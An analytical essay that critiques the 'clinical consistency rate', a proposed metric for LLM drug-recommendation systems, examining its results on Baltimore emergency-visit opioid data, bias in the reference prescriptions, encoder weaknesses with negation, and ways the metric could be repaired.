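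Other reasons that Williams and colleagues mention are the patient's preferences, the resources available at the time and what the patient has at home. *Tricyclic antidepressants for major depressive disorder*, a Dutch study of an older class of antidepressants, used health records and interviews with psychiatrists. It found that guidelines often motivated the choice of these drugs, but that the preferences of patients and psychiatrists also strongly guided it. The drug name in the record doesn't show whether the choice came from a patient's wish, which is a good reason to depart from the usual drug, or from a psychiatrist's preference, which may be no more than habit.

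A doctor may also sensibly choose a cheaper drug over a slightly better one when the patient pays out of pocket. *The Cost of Medications at a Student-Run Free Clinic in New Haven* (See, Hegde and colleagues, 2024) reports that 64% of the clinic's patients needed financial assistance.

Researchers can remove some of these mismatches by giving the model the hospital's formulary and the patient's insurance status, so that it can suggest drugs the patient can get. But the model can also learn to suggest less treatment for patients who have usually received less.

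### How a high match rate can reproduce unequal treatment

Garza and colleagues test their system on records from an earlier study by Grasso, Kotal and Joshi, two of whom, Kotal and Grasso, worked on both papers. *Opioid and Antimicrobial Prescription Patterns During Emergency Medicine Encounters Among Uninsured Patients* (2024) examines the prescribing of opioids and antimicrobials to insured and uninsured patients. The data cover 68,969 emergency visits to the University of Maryland Medical Center in Baltimore in 2017 and 2018. Each record includes the patient's age, gender, race, insurance status, housing status, number of other illnesses and number of visits during the two years, and the urgency of the case. Garza and colleagues use only the decisions about painkillers.

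A test that treats the record as correct is poorly suited to painkillers, because researchers have repeatedly found unequal treatment of pain. *Q-Pain* (2021) cites a meta-analysis of emergency care in which Black patients were almost 40% less likely than White patients to receive any painkiller, and Hispanic patients 30% less likely. In national survey data from 2006 to 2009, emergency departments were also less likely to prescribe opioids to poorer patients, according to Pharmacy Times' *Poorer and Minority Patients Less Likely to Receive Opioid Prescriptions* (2013).

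Different medical needs don't explain all of this. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a study in which half of a sample of White medical trainees endorsed false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those beliefs predicted lower pain ratings and less accurate treatment recommendations for Black patients. The paper also cites an emergency department where men and women reported similar pain, but 56% of the men and 45% of the women received an opioid. It describes the findings on sex as less uniform than those on race.

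Choosing programs by exact match can make a gap like this much larger. If 100 men and 100 women with the same pain were treated at those rates, a program given only each patient's sex would match 56 men and 45 women, or 50.5% of the patients, by suggesting an opioid for everyone. It would match 56 men and 55 women, or 55.5%, by suggesting one for every man and no woman. The second approach scores best, but it widens the gap in treatment from 11 percentage points to 100.

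A real system has far more information about each patient, so the effect would usually be smaller. It can still arise wherever race, insurance or housing makes clinicians more or less likely to prescribe a drug. In Garza and colleagues' test, the training and test sets come from the same hospital and the same two years, with the same mix of insured and uninsured patients. Any inequality in the retrieved cases is therefore likely to be in the reference standard too, and copying it would raise the score.

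Garza and colleagues write that their system "generalized effectively across vulnerable subgroups", including uninsured patients and those without housing, but they give no results for these groups. Even equal match rates for insured and uninsured patients would be weak reassurance, because if doctors had undertreated the uninsured, a system that matched every prescription would undertreat them too. Evaluators could learn more by changing only the insurance status in a record and checking whether the suggestion changes.

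A gap in prescribing between groups also doesn't show which group received the right care. With opioids, the patients who received more may have received too much. To correct the recorded prescriptions, an evaluator would need to know what each patient needed, which can't be determined from prescription data alone.

### What a match rate can still reveal

The record can still show when a program departs far from what doctors do. In the example with drugs A, B and C, a program that suggests only those three drugs must score at least 20%, the score it would get by naming C every time. A program that scores 5% over thousands of such patients must therefore be suggesting something else for many of them. Doctors may be wrong as a group, but such a large departure from their practice needs a good explanation.

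In Williams and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, departed grossly from the record. With the simplest prompt, it recommended antibiotics at 804 of the 1,000 emergency visits, while the treating doctors had ordered them at 172. It matched the record 35% of the time, and no prompt raised this above 43%. Reasonable differences between doctors can't explain this, since the resident matched the record 78% of the time using the same notes.

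The obstetricians' disagreements were much milder. In 16 of their 31 mismatches on colleagues' cases, one obstetrician chose the pressure device and the other chose to block an artery. None of them proposed a hysterectomy for a woman whose bleeding a colleague had controlled with the device.

A second clinician's match rate therefore helps interpret the model's. For example, a model that matches 45% of recorded prescriptions looks poor against 100%, but it is close to a doctor who matches 48%. The comparison is fair only if the doctor works on the same cases from the same information. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, which is about AI systems that judge clinical work, recommends using several clinicians who at first see neither the AI's answers nor one another's. Williams and colleagues relied mainly on one resident with two years of postgraduate training. An emergency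 physician independently labelled a tenth of the visits, agreed with the resident 79% of the time, and had comparable accuracy.

The evaluator also needs the score for always giving the most common answer. Without it, GPT-4-turbo would look better than a doctor on the antibiotic test. Even with both comparisons, a program can get a respectable score while making bad suggestions. Suppose it names drug A for 76% of patients and a dangerous drug D, which no competent doctor would choose, for the other 24%. If its choice between A and D is unrelated to what the doctors prescribed, it matches half of the 76%, or 38%, the same as the second doctor. The evaluator would have to read the suggestions that didn't match to find drug D.

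## The clinical consistency rate and its first results

A clinician has to spend time reading the mismatches to find a dangerous drug among them. Garza and colleagues sort the mismatches automatically with the *clinical consistency rate* (CCR), which checks whether a similar past patient received the suggested treatment. In the first test of the CCR, their system scored 82%, with an exact match rate of 61%.

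### The Baltimore visits and the three questions

Garza and colleagues split the 68,969 emergency visits in the Baltimore records into a training set (70%, about 48,300 visits), a validation set (15%) and a test set (15%, about 10,300 visits). No patient appears in more than one set, and all three sets have a similar mix of prescriptions.

The system had to answer three yes-or-no questions about each visit:

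- Did the patient receive a non-opioid painkiller, such as ibuprofen, acetaminophen or naproxen, during the visit?
- Did the doctor prescribe an opioid, such as oxycodone or tramadol, at discharge?
- Did the doctor prescribe an opioid at a standard dosage, meaning within safety guidelines (for example, at most three days' supply at the lowest dosage)?

Anyone with a yes on the third question also has a yes on the second. None of the questions is about which drug the patient received, so the answers are the same for ibuprofen and acetaminophen.

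### The system and its competitors

The system prepares the records for searching by standardising the names of diagnoses, lab tests and drugs, and by splitting the doctors' notes into chunks of 100 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). It finds the past cases closest to a new patient and can filter them by diagnosis, date or type of medicine before adding them to the prompt. The language model then returns a ranked list of treatments.

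Garza and colleagues name T5 and LLaMA 2 as examples of language models that could do this, but they don't say which model produced the results. Both were already old in October 2025, so if either was tested, the scores are weak evidence of what newer models could do with the same records.

The paper also doesn't make clear which past cases the system could search. It describes putting "all records" into the searchable collection and doesn't mention leaving out the test visits, so a search may have returned the patient's own visit. The exact match rate of 61% suggests that the system wasn't simply copying the recorded prescriptions, but seeing them might still have helped it match some.

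The system was compared with five conventional programs that learn from tables of data. Logistic regression computes a weighted score from the patient's characteristics. A decision tree splits patients into groups by one characteristic after another. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, and gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates patients who received a treatment from those who didn't.

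These five programs received only structured data such as age, urgency and the number of other illnesses. The language model system also received the notes and the retrieved cases. If it performs better, the notes, the cases or the language model could be the reason, and the test can't separate their effects.

The table shows how often each method answered each question correctly, in percent.

| Method | Opioid | Opioid at standard dosage | Non-opioid painkiller |
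|---|---|---|---|
| Language model system | 86 | 90 | 84 |
| Gradient boosting | 87 | 88 | 85 |
| Support vector machine | 81 | 88 | 82 |
| Logistic regression | 80 | 88 | 83 |
| Random forest | 79 | 87 | 81 |
| Decision tree | 78 | 87 | 81 |

Gradient boosting does about as well as the language model system without reading any notes. It is one point more accurate on two of the questions and two points less accurate on the third. The language model system has a slightly higher AUROC on all three questions, with values of 0.91, 0.93 and 0.90 against 0.90, 0.91 and 0.89 for gradient boosting. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who received the treatment than to one who didn't. Calculating it requires a graded score for each patient, and Garza and colleagues don't explain how they got one from a model that writes text.

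### How many patients received an opioid?

These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how many patients received each treatment, which Garza and colleagues don't report. *Opioids Prescribed to Adults at Discharge From Emergency Departments* (2023), from the US National Center for Health Statistics, reports that doctors nationally prescribed an opioid at discharge at 12.2% of adult emergency visits in the same years, 2017 and 2018. If the Baltimore rate were the same, a program that always answered "no opioid" would be right 88% of the time and beat all six methods on the first question.

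The published scores imply a much higher rate in Baltimore. If a share *π* of patients received an opioid, a method with precision *P* and recall *R* is wrong about this share of all patients:

$$\text{error}=\pi\left[(1-R)+\frac{R(1-P)}{P}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets covers patients who received an opioid that the method did not predict, and the second covers patients for whom it wrongly predicted one. For the language model system, *P* is 0.85, *R* is 0.83 and the error is 0.14, so *π* is 0.44. The same calculation gives values between 0.44 and 0.48 for the other five methods.

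At a rate of 44%, always answering "no opioid" would be right for only a little over half of the patients, and all six methods do far better. But that rate would be more than three times the national one, and NCHS found no more than 14.5% in any of the insurance groups it lists. Perhaps most patients in the dataset came in with pain, or the researchers selected visits to balance the answers, though they describe neither.

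### The rule

The CCR combines exact match with a second way to pass. For a patient *P*, let *T̂* be the suggested treatment, *T\** the recorded one and *C* the set of retrieved cases. The suggestion is clinically consistent if

$$\hat T=T^*\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat T\in T_d\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{sim}(P,d)\ge 0.80\ \text{ for some } d\in C$$

Here *T*<sub>d</sub> is the set of treatments that past patient *d* received, and sim is the cosine similarity between the two patients' embeddings. A suggestion that passes only by the second route is a *justified deviation*. "Justified" means only that the suggestion has a precedent in a similar past patient, which may or may not be a good reason to prescribe the treatment.

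The CCR is the exact match rate plus the share of test cases with justified deviations, so it can never be lower than the exact match rate.

A suggestion passes if at least one similar patient received the same medicine. For example, if nine similar patients received ibuprofen and a tenth received acetaminophen, a suggestion of acetaminophen passes. Garza and colleagues base similarity on demographics, the presenting complaint and the diagnosis; their list doesn't include allergies or current medicines.

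Suppose again that the 65-year-old man's doctor prescribed ibuprofen for his back pain, while the system suggests acetaminophen, the drug in both retrieved cases. The similarity scores of those cases aren't public, so suppose they are 0.84 for the 67-year-old and 0.78 for the 63-year-old. Only the 67-year-old's case meets the threshold, but one case is enough for the suggestion to count towards the CCR, even though it fails exact match.

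If both men had scored 0.79, the same suggestion would have failed on both measures. Naproxen would fail no matter how similar the men were, because neither received it.

### The results

The first two columns of numbers below are the published results, and the other two are calculated from them. The share of mismatches accepted is the CCR minus the exact match rate, divided by the share of suggestions that didn't match the record.

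| Method | CCR (%) | Exact match (%) | Justified deviations (points) | Share of mismatches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model system | 82.0 | 61.0 | 21 | 54% |
| Gradient boosting | 78.0 | 59.0 | 19 | 46% |
| Support vector machine | 72.0 | 57.0 | 15 | 35% |
| Random forest | 70.0 | 55.0 | 15 | 33% |
| Logistic regression | 68.0 | 52.0 | 16 | 33% |
| Decision tree | 65.0 | 48.0 | 17 | 33% |

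The relaxed rule raises every method's score by 15 to 21 points. The ranking stays the same, but the language model system's lead over gradient boosting grows from two points to four.

Most of the four-point lead comes from the rule accepting a larger share of the language model system's mismatches. If the rule had accepted 46% of them, as it did for gradient boosting, the system's CCR would have been 61 + 0.46 × 39, or about 79%, which is only one point above gradient boosting.

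The remaining 18% of the system's suggestions matched neither the record nor a retrieved case that was similar enough. This is surprising, because Garza and colleagues designed the system to base its advice on precedents. The model may not have used the cases in its prompt, or it may have relied on cases with a similarity below 0.80.

### What counts as a treatment?

In the back pain example, each drug is a separate treatment, but Garza and colleagues never define "treatment" for the CCR. Their sample output is a complete order with a drug, dose and frequency. If a treatment is the whole order, a past patient who took 500 mg of acetaminophen wouldn't support a suggestion of 650 mg. If it is only the answers to the three yes-or-no questions, acetaminophen and ibuprofen are the same treatment, and the suggestion for the man with back pain is an exact match.

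"Treatment" most likely means a set of answers to the three questions. The five conventional programs apparently learned only to answer these questions, so they couldn't have named a drug. This reading would also explain why the exact match rate is 61% when the system answers each question correctly 84% to 90% of the time, because a single wrong answer would prevent a match.

The numbers only just fit, however. The system gets 14%, 10% and 16% of the answers wrong on the three questions. Even if no patient had more than one wrong answer, only 40% of patients would have any, and the other 60% would be exact matches. Any overlap between the errors would raise that number. The reported 61% is therefore almost as low as it could be. For gradient boosting, the lowest possible rate is also 60%, and the reported rate is 59%. (Rounding in the published accuracies could account for the missing point.)

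Errors on the two opioid questions should often overlap. If a doctor prescribed an opioid at a standard dosage, a method that predicts no opioid gets both questions wrong. Given this overlap, an exact match rate well above 60% would be more plausible, so the researchers may have counted matches in some other way.

If this reading is right, the justified deviations are more serious than swapping ibuprofen for acetaminophen. The three questions allow only six consistent sets of answers, and any two sets differ in whether the patient gets a non-opioid painkiller, whether the patient gets an opioid, or whether the opioid is within the guidelines. For example, the system could suggest an opioid for someone whose doctor prescribed none, and the suggestion would count as justified under the CCR if just one similar patient had gone home with an opioid.

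### How did methods without retrieval get a CCR?

A justified deviation requires a retrieved case, and the five conventional programs don't retrieve cases. These programs still have CCR scores, but Garza and colleagues don't explain how they calculated them. The simplest way would have been to check every method's suggestions against the cases the language model system retrieved for the same patient.

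That would give the language model system an advantage, because it receives the retrieved cases before it answers and the rule then accepts treatments from those same cases. A system that always copied a treatment from a case above the threshold would score a CCR of 100%, regardless of what the doctors prescribed. The conventional programs would have to predict one of those treatments without being given the cases.

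The advantage may not have been large in practice. Gradient boosting, which was not given any cases, had 46% of its mismatches accepted, compared with 54% for the language model system. A fairer comparison would use a separate set of similar patients, withheld from all six methods, to decide which deviations to accept.

### Puzzles in the retrieval scores

Garza and colleagues also measured the quality of the retrieved cases, using the closest three, five and ten. The first row below shows the share of retrieved cases with the same treatment as the one recorded for the test patient. The second shows the average similarity of the retrieved cases to the test patient.

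| | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same treatment as recorded (%) | 71.2 | 68.4 | 63.1 |
| Average similarity | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.836 |

The average similarity rises from 0.831 for the top three cases to 0.844 for the top five. The similarities add up to 2.493 for the first three cases and 4.220 for all five, so the fourth and fifth must average about 0.864. This can't happen if the system ranks cases by that same similarity, because the fourth and fifth cases can't be more similar than the first three.

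The system can rerank cases by diagnosis or date, which could explain this. It may also have searched with one encoder while the researchers measured similarity with another, or the table may contain a mistake. The CCR depends on the same kind of similarity score, so the explanation matters for the 82% as well.

The first row is just as odd. Of the three closest cases, 71.2% had the same treatment as the record. A program that picked one of the three at random and copied its treatment would match the record 71.2% of the time, ten points more often than the language model system. Even picking from the closest ten would give 63.1%. Unless "treatment" means something different in the two tables, the system would have scored better on exact match without its language model. Garza and colleagues say the first row compares a "treatment class", which may be broader than what they used for exact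 match.

The researchers also describe the search inconsistently, saying in one place that the system keeps a fixed number of the closest cases and in another that it keeps every case above the similarity threshold. A fixed number could include cases too dissimilar to justify a suggestion, while a threshold could return hundreds of cases for a common complaint. Adding cases can only increase the number of suggestions the CCR accepts, so a CCR is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases were retrieved. The researchers don't report how many cases the system retrieved for the 82% result.

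### The threshold, the sample and the missing review

Garza and colleagues say they set the threshold at 0.80 "based on domain validation", but they don't say who did this validation, what they compared or which other thresholds they tried. Clinicians could validate a threshold by looking at pairs of patients and judging whether a treatment given to one would be reasonable for the other.

The choice of threshold could matter a lot, because the average similarity of the retrieved cases is only slightly above it. If the threshold were 0.85, a case of average similarity would no longer count. The system's CCR would fall by an unknown amount, though not below its exact match rate of 61%. Publishing the CCR at several thresholds would have shown how much of the 82% depends on this setting.

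The rates also have no error bars. If the researchers scored all of the roughly 10,300 test visits, chance variation in which patients ended up in the test set would move each rate by less than one point either way. The two-point lead over gradient boosting on exact match would then be hard to attribute to chance, at least on this dataset.

But all 12 percentages in the CCR table end in ".0", which would almost never happen by chance with 10,300 visits. The researchers may have rounded to whole numbers and printed the extra zero. Or they may have scored a sample of 100 visits, which would make every percentage a whole number. With a sample that small, the margin of error on the 61% would be almost ten points either way, and the system would lead gradient boosting by two visits on exact match and four on the CCR.

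Garza and colleagues posted the paper on 1 October 2025, and there seems to be no revised version or follow-up that settles these points. In the abstract, they call the evaluations preliminary and mention synthetic data, but they describe results only for the Baltimore visits.

The most important omission is a clinical review of the justified deviations. Garza and colleagues call them "medically justifiable alternatives", but don't report that any clinician read them. On the full test set, 21% would be about 2,200 suggestions. Even a review as small as the neurologists' in the Ugandan epilepsy study would have given a first estimate of how many of these deviations a doctor would also accept.

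## Whether a similar past case makes a prescription justified

When Garza and colleagues call a suggestion with a precedent "justified", they rely on an argument that they never set out in full. It goes roughly like this:

- A similar patient received this treatment.
- Similar patients need similar treatment.
- So the treatment is medically justifiable for this patient.

A similar past case doesn't justify a prescription on its own, because the past patient may have received a treatment they didn't need. The argument works only if doctors' past choices were mostly right and the similarity score finds patients whose medical needs are alike.

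### What a past prescription proves

Hoppe, McStay and colleagues (2017), in *Emergency Department Attending Physician Variation in Opioid Prescribing*, studied 943 patients with uncomplicated back pain at one emergency department. All went home without scans, injections or procedures, so their needs should have been fairly similar. The 23 doctors who treated them prescribed opioids at rates ranging from 3.7% to 88.1%. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the range only to 12.0% to 78.2%.

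Overall, 60% of the patients received an opioid prescription, although guidelines suggested alternatives. If a system retrieved ten of these patients at random, the ten would have a 99.4% chance of including both someone who had received an opioid and someone who hadn't. The CCR would then accept either decision for the next patient with back pain. Hoppe and colleagues conclude that the department's patients were at risk of both too much and too little opioid treatment, and a rule that accepts both decisions can't detect either problem.

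A precedent can support a treatment without proving that it is right. Most prescriptions are appropriate, so a drug that a doctor gave to a similar patient is more likely to be suitable than one that no doctor chose. How much more likely depends on how many past cases the rule can draw on.

### How easily a precedent turns up

If doctors give a treatment to a share *q* of similar patients, the chance that it appears at least once among *k* independent cases is

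$$1-(1-q)^k$$

In ten similar cases, a mistake that doctors make 5% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>), and a choice they make 20% of the time has an 89% chance.

The table compares this mistake with a reasonable choice that doctors make in 20% of similar patients. The last column applies if half of a system's mismatches are mistakes and half are reasonable choices.

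| Similar cases | Mistake passes | Reasonable choice passes | Share of accepted mismatches that are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 77% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 69% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% | 52% |

Adding cases raises the score but makes a precedent weaker evidence. With one case, finding a precedent raises the chance that a mismatch is reasonable from 50% to 80%. With 50 cases, the chance rises only to 52%, because almost every mismatch, reasonable or not, has a precedent.

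These rates are realistic. In the Michigan urgent care study that Page describes, clinics prescribed opioids in 4.6% of cases of musculoskeletal pain outside the back, and steroids in 23.9% of sinusitis cases. The researchers classed both as generally inappropriate. At these rates, at least one of ten similar past cases would include the opioid 38% of the time and the steroid 93% of the time.

Real cases aren't independent, since the same few doctors may have treated many of the similar patients. This lowers the average chance of finding a precedent for a mistake. For example, if only one doctor made a particular mistake, most sets of ten cases might contain none of that doctor's patients, while sets drawn mainly from that doctor's patients would probably contain the mistake several times.

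The number of possible treatments also matters, because a program is more likely to pass by chance when the list is short. A program that knows nothing about the patient and picks at random from equally common treatments may happen to match the recorded prescription, and each similar case adds another prescription it could match.

| Possible treatments | Exact match | CCR, 3 similar cases | CCR, 5 similar cases | CCR, 10 similar cases |
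|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 94% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 17% | 52% | 67% | 87% |
| 50 | 2% | 8% | 11% | 20% |

The three questions in the Baltimore test allow six sets of answers. If each set counts as one "treatment", a program that guesses could score 87% with ten similar cases, more than the language model system's 82%. The actual score from guessing was probably lower, because some answers are more common and similar patients tend to receive similar treatment. The published results don't include enough detail to calculate how much lower.

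A program can do better than guessing by naming a common treatment every time. In the earlier example with drugs A, B and C, even a program that always named C, the least popular of the three, would pass the CCR 91% of the time with ten similar cases.

A lower similarity threshold has the same effect as adding cases. Suppose the ten retrieved cases have scores spaced evenly from 0.791 to 0.881, averaging 0.836, the same as the closest ten cases in the Baltimore test. Nine of them reach a threshold of 0.80, but only four reach 0.85. The 5% mistake would have a precedent 37% of the time at the lower threshold and 19% at the higher one.

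### When a whole area has the same habit

MacKenna, Curtis and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Patterns of Clinical Interest in Clinicians' Treatment Preferences*, searched English prescribing data for drugs that a few areas use far more than the rest of the country. Pericyazine, an old antipsychotic, made up 0.6% of antipsychotic prescriptions in England but 24.1% in Norwich. Promazine, another old antipsychotic, made up 1.1% nationally and 29.9% in Bolton.

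If each prescription counted as a past case, ten random cases from Norwich would include pericyazine 94% of the time, compared with 6% for ten random cases from across England. Whether a suggestion of pericyazine passed for the same patient would therefore depend largely on where the past cases came from.

MacKenna and colleagues don't judge whether the drug was right for any of these patients. They note that England's national guidelines don't mention it, and that a 2014 review found only five suitable studies and couldn't determine how well it treats schizophrenia. But the drug had appeared on a local list of recommended drugs. The Norwich precedents may reflect that list more than thousands of separate judgements about what each patient needed.

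### Two notes that differ by one word

Suppose a past patient's note reads: "34-year-old woman, sore throat and fever for two days, strep test positive. No penicillin allergy." Her doctor prescribed amoxicillin, a common treatment for strep throat. A new patient's note is identical except that the last sentence reads "Penicillin allergy." Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so it could kill her.

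The CCR's similarity score covers demographics, the presenting complaint and the diagnosis, which are the same for both women. Their similarity is therefore exactly 1, and a suggestion of amoxicillin passes. It would still pass if the threshold were raised from 0.80 to 0.99.

Garza and colleagues include allergies in their system's input data, and they write that its suggestions must take account of contraindications (reasons why a patient shouldn't take a drug). A good model might well use the allergy record to choose another antibiotic. But the CCR can't show whether it did, because amoxicillin would pass too.

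Comparing the patients' whole notes would be an obvious improvement, but it would rely on encoders, which are often poor at telling a statement from its opposite. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarity to score phrases that language models had extracted from medical reports. "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" had similarities between 0.80 and 0.96, all of which reach the CCR's threshold, and the highest came from a medical encoder. Spaanderman and colleagues advise handling negation with rule-based variables instead.

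General-purpose encoders have the same weakness. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation the higher similarity score, and the ninth scored both the same. Across many sentence pairs that people had rated very similar in meaning, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation only 77% of the time.

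Cao also found that encoders score similarity on very different scales. Sentence pairs that people considered very dissimilar mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.8, but with one family of encoders, E5, they scored between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.80 may be fairly strict with one encoder but accept almost any patient as similar with another.

Encoders also have difficulty with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For three-digit whole numbers, the average was 50.6%.

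Deng and colleagues warn that the same problem could affect medical notes, where a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal and 180/110 is dangerous. Their test used invented financial sentences and required more than telling two numbers apart, because the encoder also had to reflect that 20 is more than 15. Even so, the results give little reason to trust a similarity score to separate a patient with healthy kidneys from one who needs a lower dose because of poor kidney function.

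Garza and colleagues don't report testing how Clinical SBERT, the encoder used for the CCR, handles allergies. A simple test would be to take a hundred notes, reverse the sentence about allergies in each one, and count how many pairs of original and altered notes fall below 0.80.

The allergy may also be missing from the text that the encoder receives. Patients' records are often too long for a language model to read at once, so a search program first picks out the relevant parts. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) argues that errors in this search will limit medical AI tools more than the models' false statements will. Garza and colleagues' system can restrict a record to a recent period, such as the past 90 days. An allergy mentioned only in a note from two years ago would then be left out.

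Better encoders could solve part of the problem. In *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), a model that matches chest X-rays with text barely separated "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) from "no pleural effusion". Training on statements with opposite meanings separated them clearly. Cao improved existing encoders by giving more weight to the embedding entries that carry information about negation. Cao recommends this only for tasks where negation matters, since other tasks depend more on the topic.

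But even an encoder that captured the meaning of every word would give each pair of patients the same similarity score regardless of which drug the model suggested. The difference between the two women with strep throat doesn't matter if the model suggests acetaminophen for the fever, but ignoring it is dangerous if the model suggests amoxicillin. Judging whether a past case justifies a prescription requires knowing which facts matter for that drug.

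### When the same cases prompt and grade the model

The chance calculations above apply to a system that hasn't seen the similar cases. A system that copies a treatment from a case above the threshold always passes, even if the treatment was a mistake.

Suppose the records of both cases retrieved for the man with back pain wrongly listed oxycodone instead of acetaminophen. If the model copied the order, as it did with acetaminophen, it would suggest an opioid for a man who has never taken one. If at least one of the cases was similar enough, the CCR would count this suggestion as justified because of the same error that caused it.

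*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind outside medicine. The experiment varies the facts of a past case and its recorded outcome separately, to measure how much a wrong outcome affects a language model's decision when the prompt also contains written rules. Developers of a prescribing system could run the same test by swapping the treatments in retrieved records. If the model follows the swapped treatments against medical advice, it is copying the records, even if its CCR is high.

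Garza and colleagues could reply that a test should reward their system for following precedents, because that is what it is supposed to do. They write that its recommendations should reflect "institutional knowledge or historical cases". On that view, the CCR is a reasonable check of whether the system uses the cases it retrieves. But it isn't independent evidence that the treatments are medically justifiable, because the model was told to use the cases that support them.

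The CCR may even penalise a model for adapting a precedent sensibly. Case-based reasoning involves revising a past solution where it doesn't fit the new problem. Suppose all the retrieved patients with strep throat received amoxicillin, and the new patient did too because her doctor overlooked her allergy. A model that accounted for the allergy and suggested a safe antibiotic would fail both parts of the CCR, while one that copied amoxicillin would pass both.

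Garza and colleagues recommend retrieving varied cases so that the model doesn't repeat "a single treatment pattern". This is sensible for a system that helps doctors, but it also makes the CCR easier to pass, since more varied cases usually contain more treatments that count as justified.

### Good treatments without a precedent

The CCR can also reject a correct treatment because it is new. According to *Context factors in clinical decision-making*, new guidelines often take several years to reach routine practice. If 2% of similar patients have received a newly recommended treatment, there is an 18% chance that at least one of ten such patients received it. For the mistake made in 5% of similar patients, the chance is 40%, so the CCR would accept the mistake more than twice as often as the better treatment.

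Some treatments are too new to have a precedent in older records. US regulators approved suzetrigine, a non-opioid painkiller, in January 2025, so no patient in the Baltimore records from 2017 and 2018 could have received it as an approved drug. If the CCR compares drugs by name, it would reject every suggestion of suzetrigine for those patients.

Patients with rare conditions pose a similar problem. They may have no past case above the similarity threshold, so a suggestion can pass only by exactly matching the recorded prescription. The CCR is therefore most lenient for common complaints, which have many precedents for both good and bad choices, and strictest for the unusual patients for whom Garza and colleagues consider their system particularly valuable.

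One argument for this caution is that an unusual suggestion deserves a second look. Hospitals already use software based on that idea. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes MedAware, a commercial program that learns from past records which drugs are likely for which patients and warns doctors about very unlikely orders. In one study, chart reviewers found about three-quarters of its warnings valid and 75% of those clinically useful, or about 56% of all warnings.

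A later study at two Boston hospitals had similar results. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of warnings clinically valid, and that the hospitals' existing software would have missed 68.2% of all the warnings.

These results are good evidence that a drug is worth checking if doctors almost never give it to similar patients, but not that a drug is probably fine because one similar patient received it. MedAware estimates how likely an order is for a given patient, whereas the CCR measures only whether the treatment has appeared at least once.

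### What precedents are good for

Precedents are still useful in practice because a doctor can check the past case behind a suggestion, which Garza and colleagues' system can cite. A doctor who noticed that the past patient, unlike the current one, had no penicillin allergy could quickly reject the amoxicillin. But such checks don't make the CCR more reliable, because the score is computed without anyone opening the cases.

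Precedents also reflect the local formulary, which a national guideline may not. Once the records are searchable, a computer can check for precedents almost as easily as for exact matches.

The CCR removes some of exact match's false penalties. If a doctor prescribed carvedilol and similar patients received metoprolol, the CCR can accept metoprolol without a clinician having to list every acceptable pair of drugs in advance. It also rejects a dangerous drug, such as drug D in the earlier example, as long as the records contain no similar patient who was prescribed it.

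The CCR counts a treatment as a precedent even if it failed. A more careful use of past cases would consider the patients' outcomes. *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019) describes a consultation service at Stanford that answers doctors' questions using the records of similar patients. A data specialist assembles the patient groups, a data scientist compares their outcomes, and a physician interprets the results.

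In one consultation, the team compared 760 patients whose first blood test showed slightly raised levels of certain antibody fragments with 1,012 patients whose levels were normal. Patients with raised levels were more likely to develop a blood cancer, even after the team matched patients on age, sex, past diagnoses and treatments.

Gombar and colleagues estimate that each consultation costs about $550. They argue that automated tools presenting results directly to doctors are unlikely to be rigorous enough, because health records are incomplete and the statistical methods have limits. The CCR is far cheaper partly because it leaves out the comparison of outcomes and the expert who interprets it.

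### Repairing the rule

Copying is the easiest problem to fix. Researchers could randomly divide the past patients into two groups, put cases from one group in the model's prompt, and grade its suggestions against cases from the other. A rare mistake copied from the prompt would then pass only if it also occurred in the second group.

This wouldn't help with habits that doctors at a hospital share, because both groups would contain them. Grading with another hospital's records would make a habit like pericyazine in Norwich much easier to spot, but it would also penalise suggestions that sensibly follow the local formulary. Reporting the scores from both hospitals' records would show how much of the agreement depends on local practice.

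Requiring several precedents would reduce the influence of isolated mistakes. Chung and colleagues already do something similar when generating suggestions. They collect the drugs that recur across retrieved cases, then pass the evidence to the model. The table shows what a stricter rule would do with ten independent cases.

| Precedents required | 5% mistake passes | 20% reasonable choice passes |
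|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 89% |
| 2 | 9% | 62% |
| 3 | 1% | 32% |

Requiring two precedents blocks most of the mistakes here and keeps most of the reasonable choices, so it looks like a good compromise. But counting precedents can't distinguish a common mistake from a common good choice. If three were required, the steroids that clinics gave to 23.9% of sinusitis patients would pass 44% of the time, more often than the reasonable choice in the table. Requiring three would also make it even harder for new treatments to pass.

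A separate contraindication check would catch the penicillin allergy. Before accepting a deviation, a program could compare the suggested drug with the patient's allergies, current medicines and kidney function, and reject it if there is a serious conflict. Garza and colleagues' design includes an optional safety check on the system's suggestions, but the CCR's definition doesn't. The check would catch only recorded problems. It would miss that the man with back pain was already taking the maximum dose of acetaminophen if he had bought it himself and nobody had written it down.

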